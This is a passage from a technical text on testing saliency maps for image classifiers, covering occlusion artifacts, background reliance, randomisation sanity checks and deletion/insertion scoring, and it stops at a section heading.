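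Gu and Tresp tested their method by replacing a 9-pixel square around each map's highest-scoring pixel with a constant color. Across 1000 images, this lowered the log-odds more for their maps than for those from LIME or ordinary prediction difference analysis. The result supports the location of the peak but provides little evidence about whether the rest of the map is right.

### Small changes in probability can be large in bits

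Because log-odds magnify changes near a probability of 1, the weight of evidence partly counteracts saturation, but it also magnifies small effects of the background. A fall from 0.9999 to 0.999 is worth

$$\log_2\frac{0.9999}{0.0001} - \log_2\frac{0.999}{0.001} \approx 13.3 - 10.0 = 3.3 \text{ bits}$$

The Laplace correction for ImageNet reduces this to about 1.0 bit. That is still as much as a fall from 0.50 to 0.33.

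Such a score dominates the map only if the other scores are lower. If removing one window on the object lowers the probability from 0.9999 to 0.5, that window scores about 10 bits and the background's 1 bit looks faint. But if the object is saturated, there may be no window on it that lowers the probability below 0.9995, so its windows score at most about 0.5 bits. The background window then has twice the object's highest score, and it appears in the strongest red because heat maps usually scale their colors to the largest value.

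A single filler can produce a score of this size. Suppose nine of ten fillers leave the probability at 0.9999, while the tenth happens to resemble something else and lowers it to 0.99. The average is 0.9989, which gives a score of about 1.1 bits after the correction. Prediction difference analysis averages the probabilities before converting them to bits, so when the classifier is nearly certain, the filler that lowers the probability most accounts for almost the whole score. Overlapping windows reduce the effect of a rare filler like this, but not the effect of a consistent response to the filler, such as VGG's apparent response to random texture on a plain wall in the swimsuit photograph.

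Redrawing the map as differences in probability shows how much of it depends on the log-odds scale. If the image is saturated, the new map may be almost blank, which means that removing any single window barely changes the predicted probability. Printing the largest score next to the map also helps, because a map that peaks at 0.5 bits can otherwise look the same as one that peaks at 10.

### How one pixel becomes a square

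Averaging over windows blurs a map even if the filler and the scale cause no problems. Suppose a single pixel decides the prediction, so every window that covers it scores $v$ and every other window scores 0. With windows 10 pixels wide, a pixel's final score depends on how many of its 100 windows also cover the decisive pixel. At a horizontal distance $dx$ and a vertical distance $dy$ of up to 9 pixels, the score is

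$$s(dx, dy) = v\,\frac{(10 - |dx|)(10 - |dy|)}{100}$$

The decisive pixel scores $v$, its direct neighbors score $0.9v$ and a pixel five columns away scores $0.5v$. One pixel therefore leaves a mark of 19 × 19 = 361 pixels, 61 of which have at least half the maximum score. If every pixel of an object 40 pixels wide matters, the mark is 58 pixels wide. It covers more than twice the object's area, and the extra area is background.

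Averaging can also hide evidence. If a pixel that contributes $+v$ is next to one that contributes $-v$ and their effects are additive, every window that covers both scores 0. The final scores of the two pixels are then only $+0.1v$ and $-0.1v$.

Repeating the test with smaller windows helps show whether a wide mark comes from a large feature or from the window's size. With windows 5 pixels wide, the mark around a single decisive pixel shrinks to 9 pixels square, while the mark around a large feature stays nearly the same size. The comparison is imperfect because a smaller window may not remove a feature that a larger one would.

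Grad-CAM maps spread for a different reason. Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid of scores, often 7 × 7, to the size of the photograph, as if each cell depended only on the pixels beneath it. Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, tested this assumption on ResNet-101 with a photograph of a bear. They used gradients to alter the photograph to move the activations in one cell toward zero, then recorded which pixels had changed most. Some cells were sensitive mainly to a small area, such as the head or an ear, and others to much of the body and the surrounding background. A cell's score can therefore appear far from the pixels that produced it. In a photograph of a bird, a variant of Grad-CAM often marked the grass as well as the bird.

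Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, traced how far the effect of a visual cue travels inside a classifier. They compared pairs of images that differed in only one cue, such as the background behind a bird. At each layer, they replaced the activations at the cue's location in the image with the cue with those from the image without it, and measured how much of the cue's effect on the output disappeared. Replacing activations in early layers removed most of the effect, but beyond a certain depth it removed little. The differences between the two runs had started to spread beyond the cue's location before that depth.

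A map built from late layers could therefore mark the bird even when the information came from the water. Occlusion and prediction difference analysis avoid this error because they change the input pixels directly and record the location of each change.

### Hollow objects with strong outlines

As Zintgraf and colleagues point out, conditional sampling gives less weight to pixels that are easy to predict. The inside of a smooth object can therefore lose its score while the outline keeps it, even if the classifier uses the inside. In Wagner and colleagues' color-swapping experiment, for example, VGG seemed to need yellow to recognize a school bus. Conditional sampling replaces a patch in the middle of a yellow panel with more yellow, so the panel would score close to zero however much VGG depends on its color.

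This effect should be strongest for small windows. For example, if brightness in a row of pixels has a standard deviation of 60 and the correlation between two pixels $d$ apart is $0.95^d$, the filler for one missing pixel with both neighbors present has a standard deviation of about 14. If ten pixels in a row are missing, the filler in the middle of the gap has a standard deviation of about 31, so it depends less on its surroundings. However, a powerful inpainting model can make even large windows predictable.

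The same effect may favor cluttered backgrounds. A two-pixel frame around a patch of grass contains little information about the individual blades inside it, so replacing the patch changes many pixel values a lot. Replacing part of an animal's smooth flank changes them much less. If the classifier responds to fine texture, the grass could score higher than the animal for this reason alone.

If an object looks hollow in the map, one can replace its interior with independent samples or a uniform color that doesn't match the surroundings. If the class score falls for several such fillers, the classifier probably uses the interior. A drop with only one mismatched filler is weaker evidence, because the filler also creates edges and colors that the classifier may respond to.

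### Negative scores on the object itself

Parts of an object can score negatively when they resemble a rival class, as the cockatoo's white body may have done. Suppose only two classes matter, with raw scores of 5 for "cockatoo" and 4 for "white wolf". The cockatoo leads by 1, which gives it a probability of 0.73. Suppose also that the white body adds 1 to the cockatoo score and 2 to the wolf score. Without the body, the scores are 4 and 2, so the lead grows to 2 and the probability rises to 0.88. The body therefore scores +1 in a map of the raw score but −1.4 bits in a map of the log-odds.

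This kind of competition is likely in ImageNet because many of its classes are similar. Its 1000 classes include 116 kinds of dog and 52 kinds of bird (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020, *Noise or Signal*). As with the elephants, a log-odds map for one breed of dog can leave most of the animal near zero and highlight only what sets that breed apart. If the breed often appears on snow, the map could highlight the snow too.

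Gu and Tresp found that prediction difference analysis put strong negative scores on parts of the object, whereas LIME and their own method put them on the surroundings. They attribute the object's negative scores to unreliable outputs for unnatural images. Competition from another class could also cause them, and one can test for this by mapping the raw scores of the target class and the second-ranked class separately. If these parts of the object raise both scores but raise the second-ranked class's score more, the negative scores reflect real competition between the classes.

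Negative scores on the surroundings aren't necessarily more accurate. In contextual prediction difference analysis, if one patch alone gives a higher output than the whole image, it lowers every other patch's score by the same amount. Irrelevant areas therefore get similar negative scores whether or not they distracted the classifier.

### When the classifier does use the background

Xiao and colleagues measured how much classifiers depend on backgrounds. They grouped ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, insect and vehicle, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly classified 82.3% of the images when the background came from the same class as the object, and 76.3% when it came from a random class. Both sets contain pasted objects, so the 6-point gap mainly measures the effect of the background's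 class. Across the classifiers they tested, the gap was 6 to 14 points for those trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 for those trained only on images from the nine classes.

The nine-class ResNet-50 also identified 43.6% of images from the background alone, where guessing would give 11.1%. The ImageNet version identified 17.8%. Xiao and colleagues removed the objects by tiling the image with a strip of its own background. They avoided neural inpainting because an inpainting model might learn, for example, to fill a gap in a flower with an insect.

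For 87.5% of the objects, they could find a background that made the classifier output the background's class. This is a worst case, since an object counts if even one of the many backgrounds they tried has this effect. They also report that the classifier needed the background in about 35% of images, meaning that it classified the original photograph correctly but failed after they pasted the object onto a random background. Some of those errors must come from the pasting or from a misleading new background. Even with backgrounds of the same class, pasting lowered the accuracy of the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 by more than 12 percentage points.

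Training a network on images with random backgrounds made it much less dependent on the background and raised its accuracy on such images by 17.3 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues show saliency maps for two photographs, and in both, the retrained network's map highlighted more of the object. Since the photographs were the same, the change must come from the network, which suggests that the original network did use some of the background its maps highlighted. Two photographs are too few to show how often this happens.

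More recent classifiers still use backgrounds. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, removed the objects from 1137 ImageNet photographs by inpainting and checked each result by eye. Six representative networks still named the missing object's class in 13.3% of cases on average, compared with 0.1% expected from guessing among 1000 classes. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one, compared with 2.9% expected by chance. Traces of the objects may have survived the inpainting, but they seem unlikely to explain most of these results.

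Bersch and colleagues also pasted objects onto 260 of the backgrounds to make about 954,000 images and tested 35 networks on them. On average, accuracy was 14.5 points lower on the backgrounds least related to the object than on those most related to it. Controlling for the object's size and position and for the difficulty of each background and cutout reduced the difference to 9.9 points. But for 76 of the 260 backgrounds, accuracy tended to rise as the object became less related to the scene. So we can't tell from the average whether the grass mattered in a particular photograph.

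*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) automated this kind of retraining with a second network that separates objects from backgrounds. The method worked even when every training image of a class had the same misleading kind of background. Comparing maps from before and after retraining could show which marks depended on the classifier's use of the background.

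### Predictions from pixels that look meaningless

A classifier may also make confident predictions from pixels that no person would choose. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, studied CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes. They repeatedly blanked the pixel whose loss lowered the classifier's confidence least, until only 5% of the pixels remained. A small network called ResNet20 classified 92.48% of these images correctly, compared with 92.52% of the full ones. Four people classified such images correctly only 19.2% of the time.

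On ImageNet, Inception-v3 needed an average of 9% of an image's pixels to reach 90% confidence. Many of these pixels were outside the object. For a pizza, they were mostly on the plate and table, and for a giant panda, they included bamboo. The pixels were also concentrated along the borders of the photographs.

These results show that such pixels can be sufficient for a prediction, but not that the classifier relies on them when it has the whole photograph. For a saturated classifier, either the bamboo or the panda alone might be enough. The search also fits its choice of pixels closely to one network. A ResNet18 network classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second network of the same design, trained separately, reached only 25.8% on them. In that respect, the subsets resemble the adversarial patterns that appear in optimized masks.

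The search algorithm may also partly cause the border pattern. Carter and colleagues used a faster algorithm for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, that algorithm also tended to select pixels near the edges, while the slower one produced a different pattern. The slower algorithm concentrated ResNet20's subsets along the bottom edge only because of how it broke ties.

Carter and colleagues also trained new networks on only the 5% subsets and got nearly the same accuracy as with full images. They conclude that the subsets contain real statistical patterns. But they had selected the pixels to preserve the original network's prediction, so the new networks could have learned that prediction from the pixels' positions. Random selection avoids this problem, and networks trained on a random 5% of each image still reached about 50% accuracy, five times the rate of guessing, so even scattered pixels carry a lot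 of information about the class.

### Telling the causes apart

Several causes can affect the same map. In the tiger photograph, for example, saturation could have lowered the animal's scores while the grass kept a small score. Replacing the grass with different grass, and then with snow, would help show whether the classifier used the grass. If both replacements lower the probability of "tiger" equally, the editing itself is the more likely cause, but if only the snow lowers it, the kind of background matters.

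The table leaves out faults specific to one method, such as the constant offset in RISE. The tests are also less certain than they would be on a classifier with a known fault, such as one trained on photographs with a planted watermark.

| Cause | What the map looks like | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Low scores all over the object, with the background about as strong | Remove several parts of the object together and see whether the class score finally falls |
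| Log-odds scale | Strong colors where the probability changes only in the third or fourth decimal place | Redraw the map as differences in probability, with a fixed color scale |
| Window averaging | A soft border around small features and edges, nearly as wide as the window | Halve the window width and see whether the border narrows |
| Predictable interiors | A strong outline around a pale middle | Refill the middle with several fillers that don't match the surroundings |
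| Rival classes | Negative scores on parts of the object | Map the raw scores of the target class and the second-ranked class |
| Real use of the background | Marks on the background that remain with different fillers and window sizes | Keep the object and compare a new background of the same kind with one of a different kind |

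## Randomisation checks

All of these tests assume that the map depends on the classifier. That assumption needs its own check, because an edge detector's output can look like a saliency map even though it uses no classifier. Adebayo and colleagues proposed altering the classifier drastically, computing the map for the same image again and seeing whether it changes. If it doesn't, the map is no use for debugging, because a broken classifier would get the same map.

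### Scrambling the weights or the labels

Adebayo and colleagues altered the classifier in two ways. In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers. They usually started at the layer that produces the class scores and worked down toward the input, computing a new map at each stage, until no trained weights remained. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained, to see which layers each method depends on. They randomised Inception-v3 in 17 blocks. They also tested smaller networks trained on MNIST digits and on Fashion MNIST, a similar set of clothing images.

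The label test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares the maps of two networks, one trained on the real labels and the other on shuffled labels. The second network is trained until it fits more than 95% of the shuffled labels. It can do this only by memorizing them, and on new images it does no better than guessing. If a map of a CT scan looks the same after training on random diagnoses, it can't be explaining the diagnosis.

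They compared each pair of maps in up to four ways:

- **Signed rank correlation:** whether the two maps put the pixels in the same order, from most negative to most positive.
- **Absolute rank correlation:** the same after dropping the signs, so that strong evidence for and against the class counts alike.
- **Structural similarity (SSIM):** whether small patches of the two maps have similar averages, contrast and patterns.
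- **Correlation of edge directions:** whether edges run the same way in each part of the two maps.

For reference, they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise. All four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

### A bird that outlasts the network

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same even when every layer was randomized, and so did guided Grad-CAM maps, which multiply a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. For a network that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with random weights, so a doctor could learn nothing from it about how the network estimated age.

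Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks had been randomised. The absolute rank correlation stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

Both results follow from multiplying by the input. Suppose one pixel has a value of 200, another has a value of 10, and the gradients at both are random. The first pixel's score will usually be larger in magnitude, whichever network the gradients come from, but its sign is equally likely to be positive or negative. The absolute map therefore still resembles the input image, while the signed map is unrelated to the original map. The effect is strongest for MNIST because its background pixels are zero, so their scores are zero whatever the gradients are.

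Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the effect of the multiplier in integrated gradients by leaving it out. Without it, the SSIM after randomization was only about half as high, and the maps looked random from the third layer onward. The signed rank correlation was near zero with or without the multiplier. So whether integrated gradients passes depends on the measure, and a heat map of absolute values, which many people print, is the most likely to mislead.

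The label test gave similar results. Gradient maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps broke into disconnected pieces. Guided backpropagation maps changed too, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Integrated gradients maps kept the digit's shape, so someone who saw only the map from the network that had memorised random labels could easily have accepted it as an explanation.

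### How random filters find edges

Adebayo and colleagues explain the edge-like maps with a network of one convolutional layer. It slides a single 3 × 3 filter $w$ over a gray image, applies a rectifier at each position and adds up the results. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the rectifier is on and 0 where it is off. The gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl}$$

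This formula depends only on the pattern of nine on-off values around the pixel, not on the pixel's own brightness. That pattern is the same everywhere in a uniform area.

A one-dimensional example shows what happens at an edge. Suppose each unit computes twice the pixel on its right minus the pixel on its left, and the image has a bright side (10) and a dark side (1):

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
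| Brightness | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rectifier on? | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Gradient | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The gradient is 1 everywhere except at the four pixels around the edge, even though one side is ten times as bright as the other. These weights are untrained, and most other choices of weights would also mark the edge.

Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but they derived the result only for this network. If it does happen in deeper networks, it would explain why a map can look sensible when the network has learned nothing.

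### Removal methods under the same test

Most methods in these experiments use gradients or similar backward passes. Adebayo and colleagues cite LIME and prediction difference analysis but tested neither. The one removal method they tested was Fong and Vedaldi's blur-mask search, and they give its results only as plots in an appendix. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) tested ten methods, none of which removes parts of the image.

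Other researchers have tested removal methods, though with few figures:

- **Masking models:** *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) randomized successive layers of the classifier, and the maps became less similar to the originals.
- **RISE for face recognition:** *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (2023) replaced the network's weights with those of a network trained for unrelated tasks. The maps turned to nonsense. This matters for faces because a heat map that always marked the center of the face would look convincing.
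- **RISE for object detectors:** *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) reports that the creators of RISE confirmed its sensitivity in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020), which adapts the method to networks that draw boxes around objects.

The claim that gray-patch occlusion, LIME and prediction difference analysis pass the randomisation checks is based on an argument, not measurements. *Generating detailed saliency maps* argues that methods that use only the classifier's outputs pass by design. They compute every score from those outputs, so if randomisation changes how the outputs respond to masking, the scores change too. Guided backpropagation has no such guarantee, because its altered backward pass does not compute the derivative of the network's output.

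The argument is right about the scores, but it doesn't follow that the map will look different. If the output is a weighted sum of pixels, replacing pixel $i$ with a filler value $r_i$ changes it by

$$w_i\,(x_i - r_i)$$

This is also the integrated-gradients score with $r$ as the baseline. With random weights, the scores have random signs, but their sizes still follow the difference between the image and the filler. On MNIST with a black filler, any window that contains only background has a score of zero for every network, so the digit's general shape stays visible in the map however the weights are randomised.

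Even on a random network, conditional sampling would probably produce maps that show outlines, because the network's output would tend to change most where the sampled replacement pixels are least accurate, at edges and in fine texture. A prediction difference map that resembles an edge map is therefore weak evidence that the classifier uses edges. Running the method on an untrained copy of the network would show how much of the pattern comes from the image and the replacement pixels alone.

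LIME's superpixels don't depend on the classifier either, so the maps for the trained and random networks have the same superpixel borders. LIME also produces few independent scores per image. With 20 superpixels of equal size, the rank correlation between two unrelated maps has a standard deviation of about 0.23, so a single image could easily give a correlation of 0.3 by chance. The standard deviation would be 0.004 for 50,176 independent pixels. A randomisation test of LIME therefore needs many images.

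Rescaling each map to its own maximum can also hide a change. A random network's output may barely respond to masking, so its scores may be much smaller than the trained network's, and rescaling removes that difference. Comparing the scores before rescaling avoids this.

### Why noise scores so well

A rule that ignored the classifier and returned fresh random noise each time would do extremely well on the weight test, since every pair of maps would be unrelated. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove a version of this for SSIM. SSIM multiplies two factors. One compares the average values of two patches $A$ and $B$, and equals 1 if the averages are the same. The other is

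$$\frac{C + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{C + \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B)}$$

where $C$ is a small constant. If the covariance can't be negative, the expected score is lowest when it is zero, as it is for independent noise. Gradients in deep networks with rectifiers behave much like noise, so part of their good result may have nothing to do with the classifier.

The formula also penalizes smooth maps. Suppose both maps run from 0 to 1, for which $C$ is usually 0.0009, and two patches have equal means and no covariance. If each patch has a variance of 0.02, as in a noisy map, the SSIM is about 0.02. If each has a variance of 0.0001, as in the flat parts of a coarse map, it is about 0.82. Two unrelated maps can thus score as very similar just because both are mostly flat. This may be why Grad-CAM's SSIM stayed about as high as guided backpropagation's in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, although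 they judged that Grad-CAM passed. RISE maps are also smooth and would have the same problem.

Regular artifacts can also raise SSIM. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) found that a randomized Faster R-CNN detector gave maps with a checkerboard pattern. The grid shifted, but SSIM stayed high because the patterns were similar.

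### What survives randomization from the top

Binder and colleagues also object to randomising from the top down, because the lower layers stay trained until the end. If those layers don't respond to a patch of still water, no later layer can, so a faithful map should leave the water blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised. They randomised VGG above its twelfth layer and found that a form of layer-wise relevance propagation still marked faces, hats and the outline of a fish, while lake surfaces and grass stayed blank.

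Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a neuron with random weights has two equally large groups of inputs, one ten times as strong as the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group's total exceeds it is about 3%. In ResNets, connections that skip a layer carry its input past the random weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were still clearly correlated. A faithful map should therefore change only a little, so a method could do better on the check by adding noise.

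For these reasons, partial randomisation is a poor basis for ranking methods. Guided backpropagation still fails the check, though, because its maps also changed little in Adebayo and colleagues' fully randomised networks, which had no trained layers left to preserve them.

Guided backpropagation does better on other tests. Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each method scored highest in 1000 ImageNet photographs. Guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation identified influential regions much better than the gradient or integrated gradients did. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, found a similar gap on VGG. They removed the highest-scoring 20% of pixels in order of score and measured how quickly the class score dropped. On this measure, where higher is better, guided backpropagation reached up to 2.30, compared with 1.85 for integrated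 gradients and 1.22 for occlusion. Part of its lead may come from tuning, because Zimmermann and Loho used separate images to choose the best layer for guided backpropagation.

The two findings are compatible. If a classifier recognises birds by their outlines, a map of outlines will mark influential pixels, even if the method would produce the same map for any classifier. However, the method would not reveal that another classifier relied on the background.

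### When there is only one thing to mark

A map might also stay the same after randomisation because of the image. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. A trained network should respond to the digit, and a random one has nothing else to respond to, so correct maps for the two networks could look alike. Most ImageNet photographs also have one main object near the centre. In causal terms, the task affects both the network and the images, which confounds the comparison.

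They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map for a trained network should differ from the map for a random one. In one task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognize the incomplete ones. For a complete digit, the trained and random networks gave clearly different guided backpropagation maps. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to classify the addition and another to classify the digit. Both networks were 99% accurate, and in the printed examples the first network's maps marked the shape and the second's marked the digit. They also put two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. The trained network's map marked the espresso, while a random network's map marked both.

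These examples show that guided backpropagation can depend on the network. The original failures still matter, because someone with ordinary photographs of single objects can't tell a trained network from a random one by looking at these maps. The failure depends on both the method and the images. Yona and Greenfeld accept the basic rule that a map for debugging must depend on the model, but they doubt that the rule is strict enough to separate good methods from bad ones.

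The outcome of a randomisation check also depends on the network, so a result for one architecture is weak evidence about another. Padmanabhan and colleagues randomised three object detectors and scored the changes by eye on 15 images. All the methods they tried did well on EfficientDet-D0, but guided backpropagation did badly on Faster R-CNN. Guided backpropagation alters the gradient only at rectifiers, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so on that network the method is identical to the ordinary gradient.

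### Two revised tests

Hedström and colleagues revised the weight test to deal with noise. Their smooth version averages the maps from 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing the trained network with the random one. This removed some of the advantage of noisy methods. The largest difference in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise explains only a small part of the original differences.

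The efficient version randomizes the whole network at once and measures how much more disordered the map becomes. It sorts the map's values into bins and computes the entropy $\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. The score is

$$\frac{\xi(\text{random}) - \xi(\text{trained})}{\xi(\text{trained})}$$

If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. Pure noise has about the same entropy before and after randomisation, so it scores about zero and no longer gets the best score. But the measure ignores where the values are. If randomisation moved every high value from the bird to the sky, each bin would hold the same number of pixels as before and the score would be zero.

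The efficient version changed the ranking of the methods considerably and put guided backpropagation above the gradient. In some settings, though, it ranked Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad (which averages gradient maps of noisy copies of the image) or a form of relevance propagation below random maps. Hedström and colleagues also scored how consistently each test behaves under small and large disturbances, with 1 as the best score. Averaged over their 16 settings, the efficient version scored 0.65, the smooth version 0.62 and the original 0.61. These gains are small, and none of the three tests is reliable enough to choose between methods.

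All ten methods, including guided backpropagation, produced at least slightly different maps when the network was randomised, so they all pass if any change is enough. How much change to require is a matter of judgment, and Adebayo and colleagues required more.

### Wrong maps that pass

Binder and colleagues recommend using the weight test only to detect whether randomising the weights affects the map, not to rank the methods that pass. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) likewise describes passing the test as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet.

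A wrong map can easily pass a randomisation check. If the sign of every score from a perfectly faithful method is reversed, evidence for the class appears as evidence against it, but the rank correlations between the trained and random networks' maps do not change. Shuffling the pixels of every map in the same fixed way also leaves these correlations unchanged, though the scores no longer match the image. A pass is therefore evidence that the map contains some information about the network, but the map may still present that information wrongly or mix it with noise.

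The same caution applies to methods designed to pass these checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation so that the object's shape largely disappears from the map when the network is randomised. This fixes a source of confusion, but maps that lose more of the shape aren't necessarily more faithful to the trained network.

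### Changing the class instead of the network

A related check keeps the network and the image the same but changes the target class. If a photograph of a lizard gets the same map for "green lizard" and "American chameleon", the map doesn't show why the classifier preferred one to the other. Dabkowski and Gal's masking network had this fault at first, marking the main object whatever class they requested.

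In *CASE*, Williamson, Dwyer and Ji (2025) tested six methods on samples of 1000 ImageNet validation photographs, keeping only those that the classifier got right. For each photograph, they made maps for the classifier's two most likely classes and measured how much the top 5% of pixels in the two maps overlapped. Unrelated maps would overlap by about 5%, and a method passed if its median overlap was significantly below 50%.

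| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| LayerCAM | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Ablation-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Score-CAM | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| CASE | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM are variants of Grad-CAM, while Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM are closer to removal methods. Ablation-CAM sets each feature map to zero and records how far the class score falls, and Score-CAM masks the image with each feature map. Removal evidently doesn't guarantee that the map will change with the class. CASE, which Williamson and colleagues introduced, subtracts the part of the gradient that the target class shares with the classes the network most often confuses it with, so it should do well on this check.

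The choice of layer can reverse the result. When Williamson and colleagues used DenseNet's final normalization layer instead of its last convolutional layer, only Score-CAM and CASE still passed. Map resolution also limits the test. On a 7 × 7 grid, the top 5% is only two or three cells, so a small shift in the peak can change the overlap a lot.

A high overlap between the maps for two classes can be correct. The classifier may use ears to recognize two kinds of elephant, and then the maps of the raw scores should look alike, as Zintgraf and colleagues found. Log-odds maps can differ much more, but even they can share their strongest pixels. If only two classes have more than negligible probability, the log-odds of one are the negative of the other's, so their maps are opposites and become identical when the signs are dropped.

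Low overlap doesn't always show that a method works either, since random maps would pass easily. In one figure, Score-CAM's maps for ResNet are often blank or look the same for both classes, although the method passed on that network. A blank map has no meaningful top 5%, so the pixels compared may have been arbitrary, which would lower the overlap. CASE's maps were more distinctive, but the pixels they marked weren't consistently more influential. Removing CASE's top pixels lowered VGG's confidence by 0.132 on average, compared with 0.154 for LayerCAM's.

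For occlusion and RISE, the check needs no extra runs of the classifier, because each run returns the scores of all classes. One can save those scores and make a map for every class from the same altered images. Differences between the maps then can't come from the choice of masks or fillers. A region highlighted for many unrelated classes is more likely to come from the object's general prominence or from the filler than from evidence for any one class.

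## Scoring a map by deleting pixels

A map can pass a randomisation check and still rank the pixels wrongly. Researchers test the ranking by removing the pixels that the map scores highest and measuring how quickly the class score falls. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the most popular version of this test, the deletion and insertion scores, along with RISE.

### Two curves and their areas

The deletion score takes four steps:

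1. Sort the pixels from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace the next batch of pixels with filler, run the classifier and record the probability of the target class.
3. Repeat until nothing of the original image remains.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed and measure the area under the curve.

A small area under the deletion curve is good because it means the probability fell early. Insertion starts from an image that is all filler and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

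Suppose a photograph is divided into four equal blocks showing a dog's head, its body, grass and sky. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 when both the head and body are visible, 0.6 when only the head is, 0.4 when only the body is, and 0 when neither is. Map A ranks the blocks head, body, grass, sky. Map B ranks them grass, head, body, sky.

| Share removed or restored | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | 1 | Area |
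|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A, deletion | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Map B, deletion | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Map A, insertion | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Map B, insertion | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.49 |

Map A does better on both scores, as it should. But the scores depend only on how the map ranks the pixels. If map A gave the head 0.26 and the sky 0.24, it would get the same scores as a map that gave them 0.9 and 0, so neither score shows whether a map exaggerates small effects.

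### The score needs a filler too

Petsiuk and colleagues use a constant color for deletion and blur for insertion. During insertion, a classifier can classify an oval patch of restored pixels on a plain canvas as a balloon, and blur makes this less likely. Blur works badly for deletion because a good classifier can usually fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. Both choices are sensible, but the two scores therefore test a map with different fillers, and each filler's faults affect its score.

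The dog example shows how this can reward a wrong map. Suppose the classifier mistakes a gray block in the grass for part of a maze. Graying out the grass then lowers "dog" from 0.9 to 0.1, and to 0 if part of the dog is also missing. Occlusion with a gray square would find drops of 0.8 for the grass, 0.5 for the head, 0.3 for the body and 0 for the sky, which is the order of map B. Deletion with the same gray gives map B a curve of 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and an area of 0.14. Map A still gets 0.21, so map B scores better because the gray fill that produced its error is also used to score it.

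Blücher and colleagues measured this advantage for Shapley values in their 2024 comparison of fillers. They made maps with four fillers and scored each map with all four, using a combined measure on which random maps get 0. Maps made with the same filler as the score ranked first for three of the four scoring fillers and came within 0.002 of first for the other. When the score used a simple form of inpainting, matching maps got 0.47 and the worst mismatched ones got 0.40. That gap is large enough to reverse close comparisons, but even the mismatched Shapley maps beat layer-wise relevance propagation (0.35) and PredDiff (0.33).

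Some newer methods explicitly optimize the score. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimizes the area under the insertion and deletion curves, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to do well on both. The search methods that Gu and colleagues improve nearly do the same, and they lead this kind of benchmark. Optimizing the score is fine for finding the shortest list of regions whose removal changes the output under a given filler, but it makes a good score weak evidence of anything more. *Learn to Rank* averages over black, mean-color and blur fillers and adds other measures to rule out an artifact of its objective. This helps, although one of those measures compares the maps with object outlines and so tests plausibility.

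### Retraining after removal

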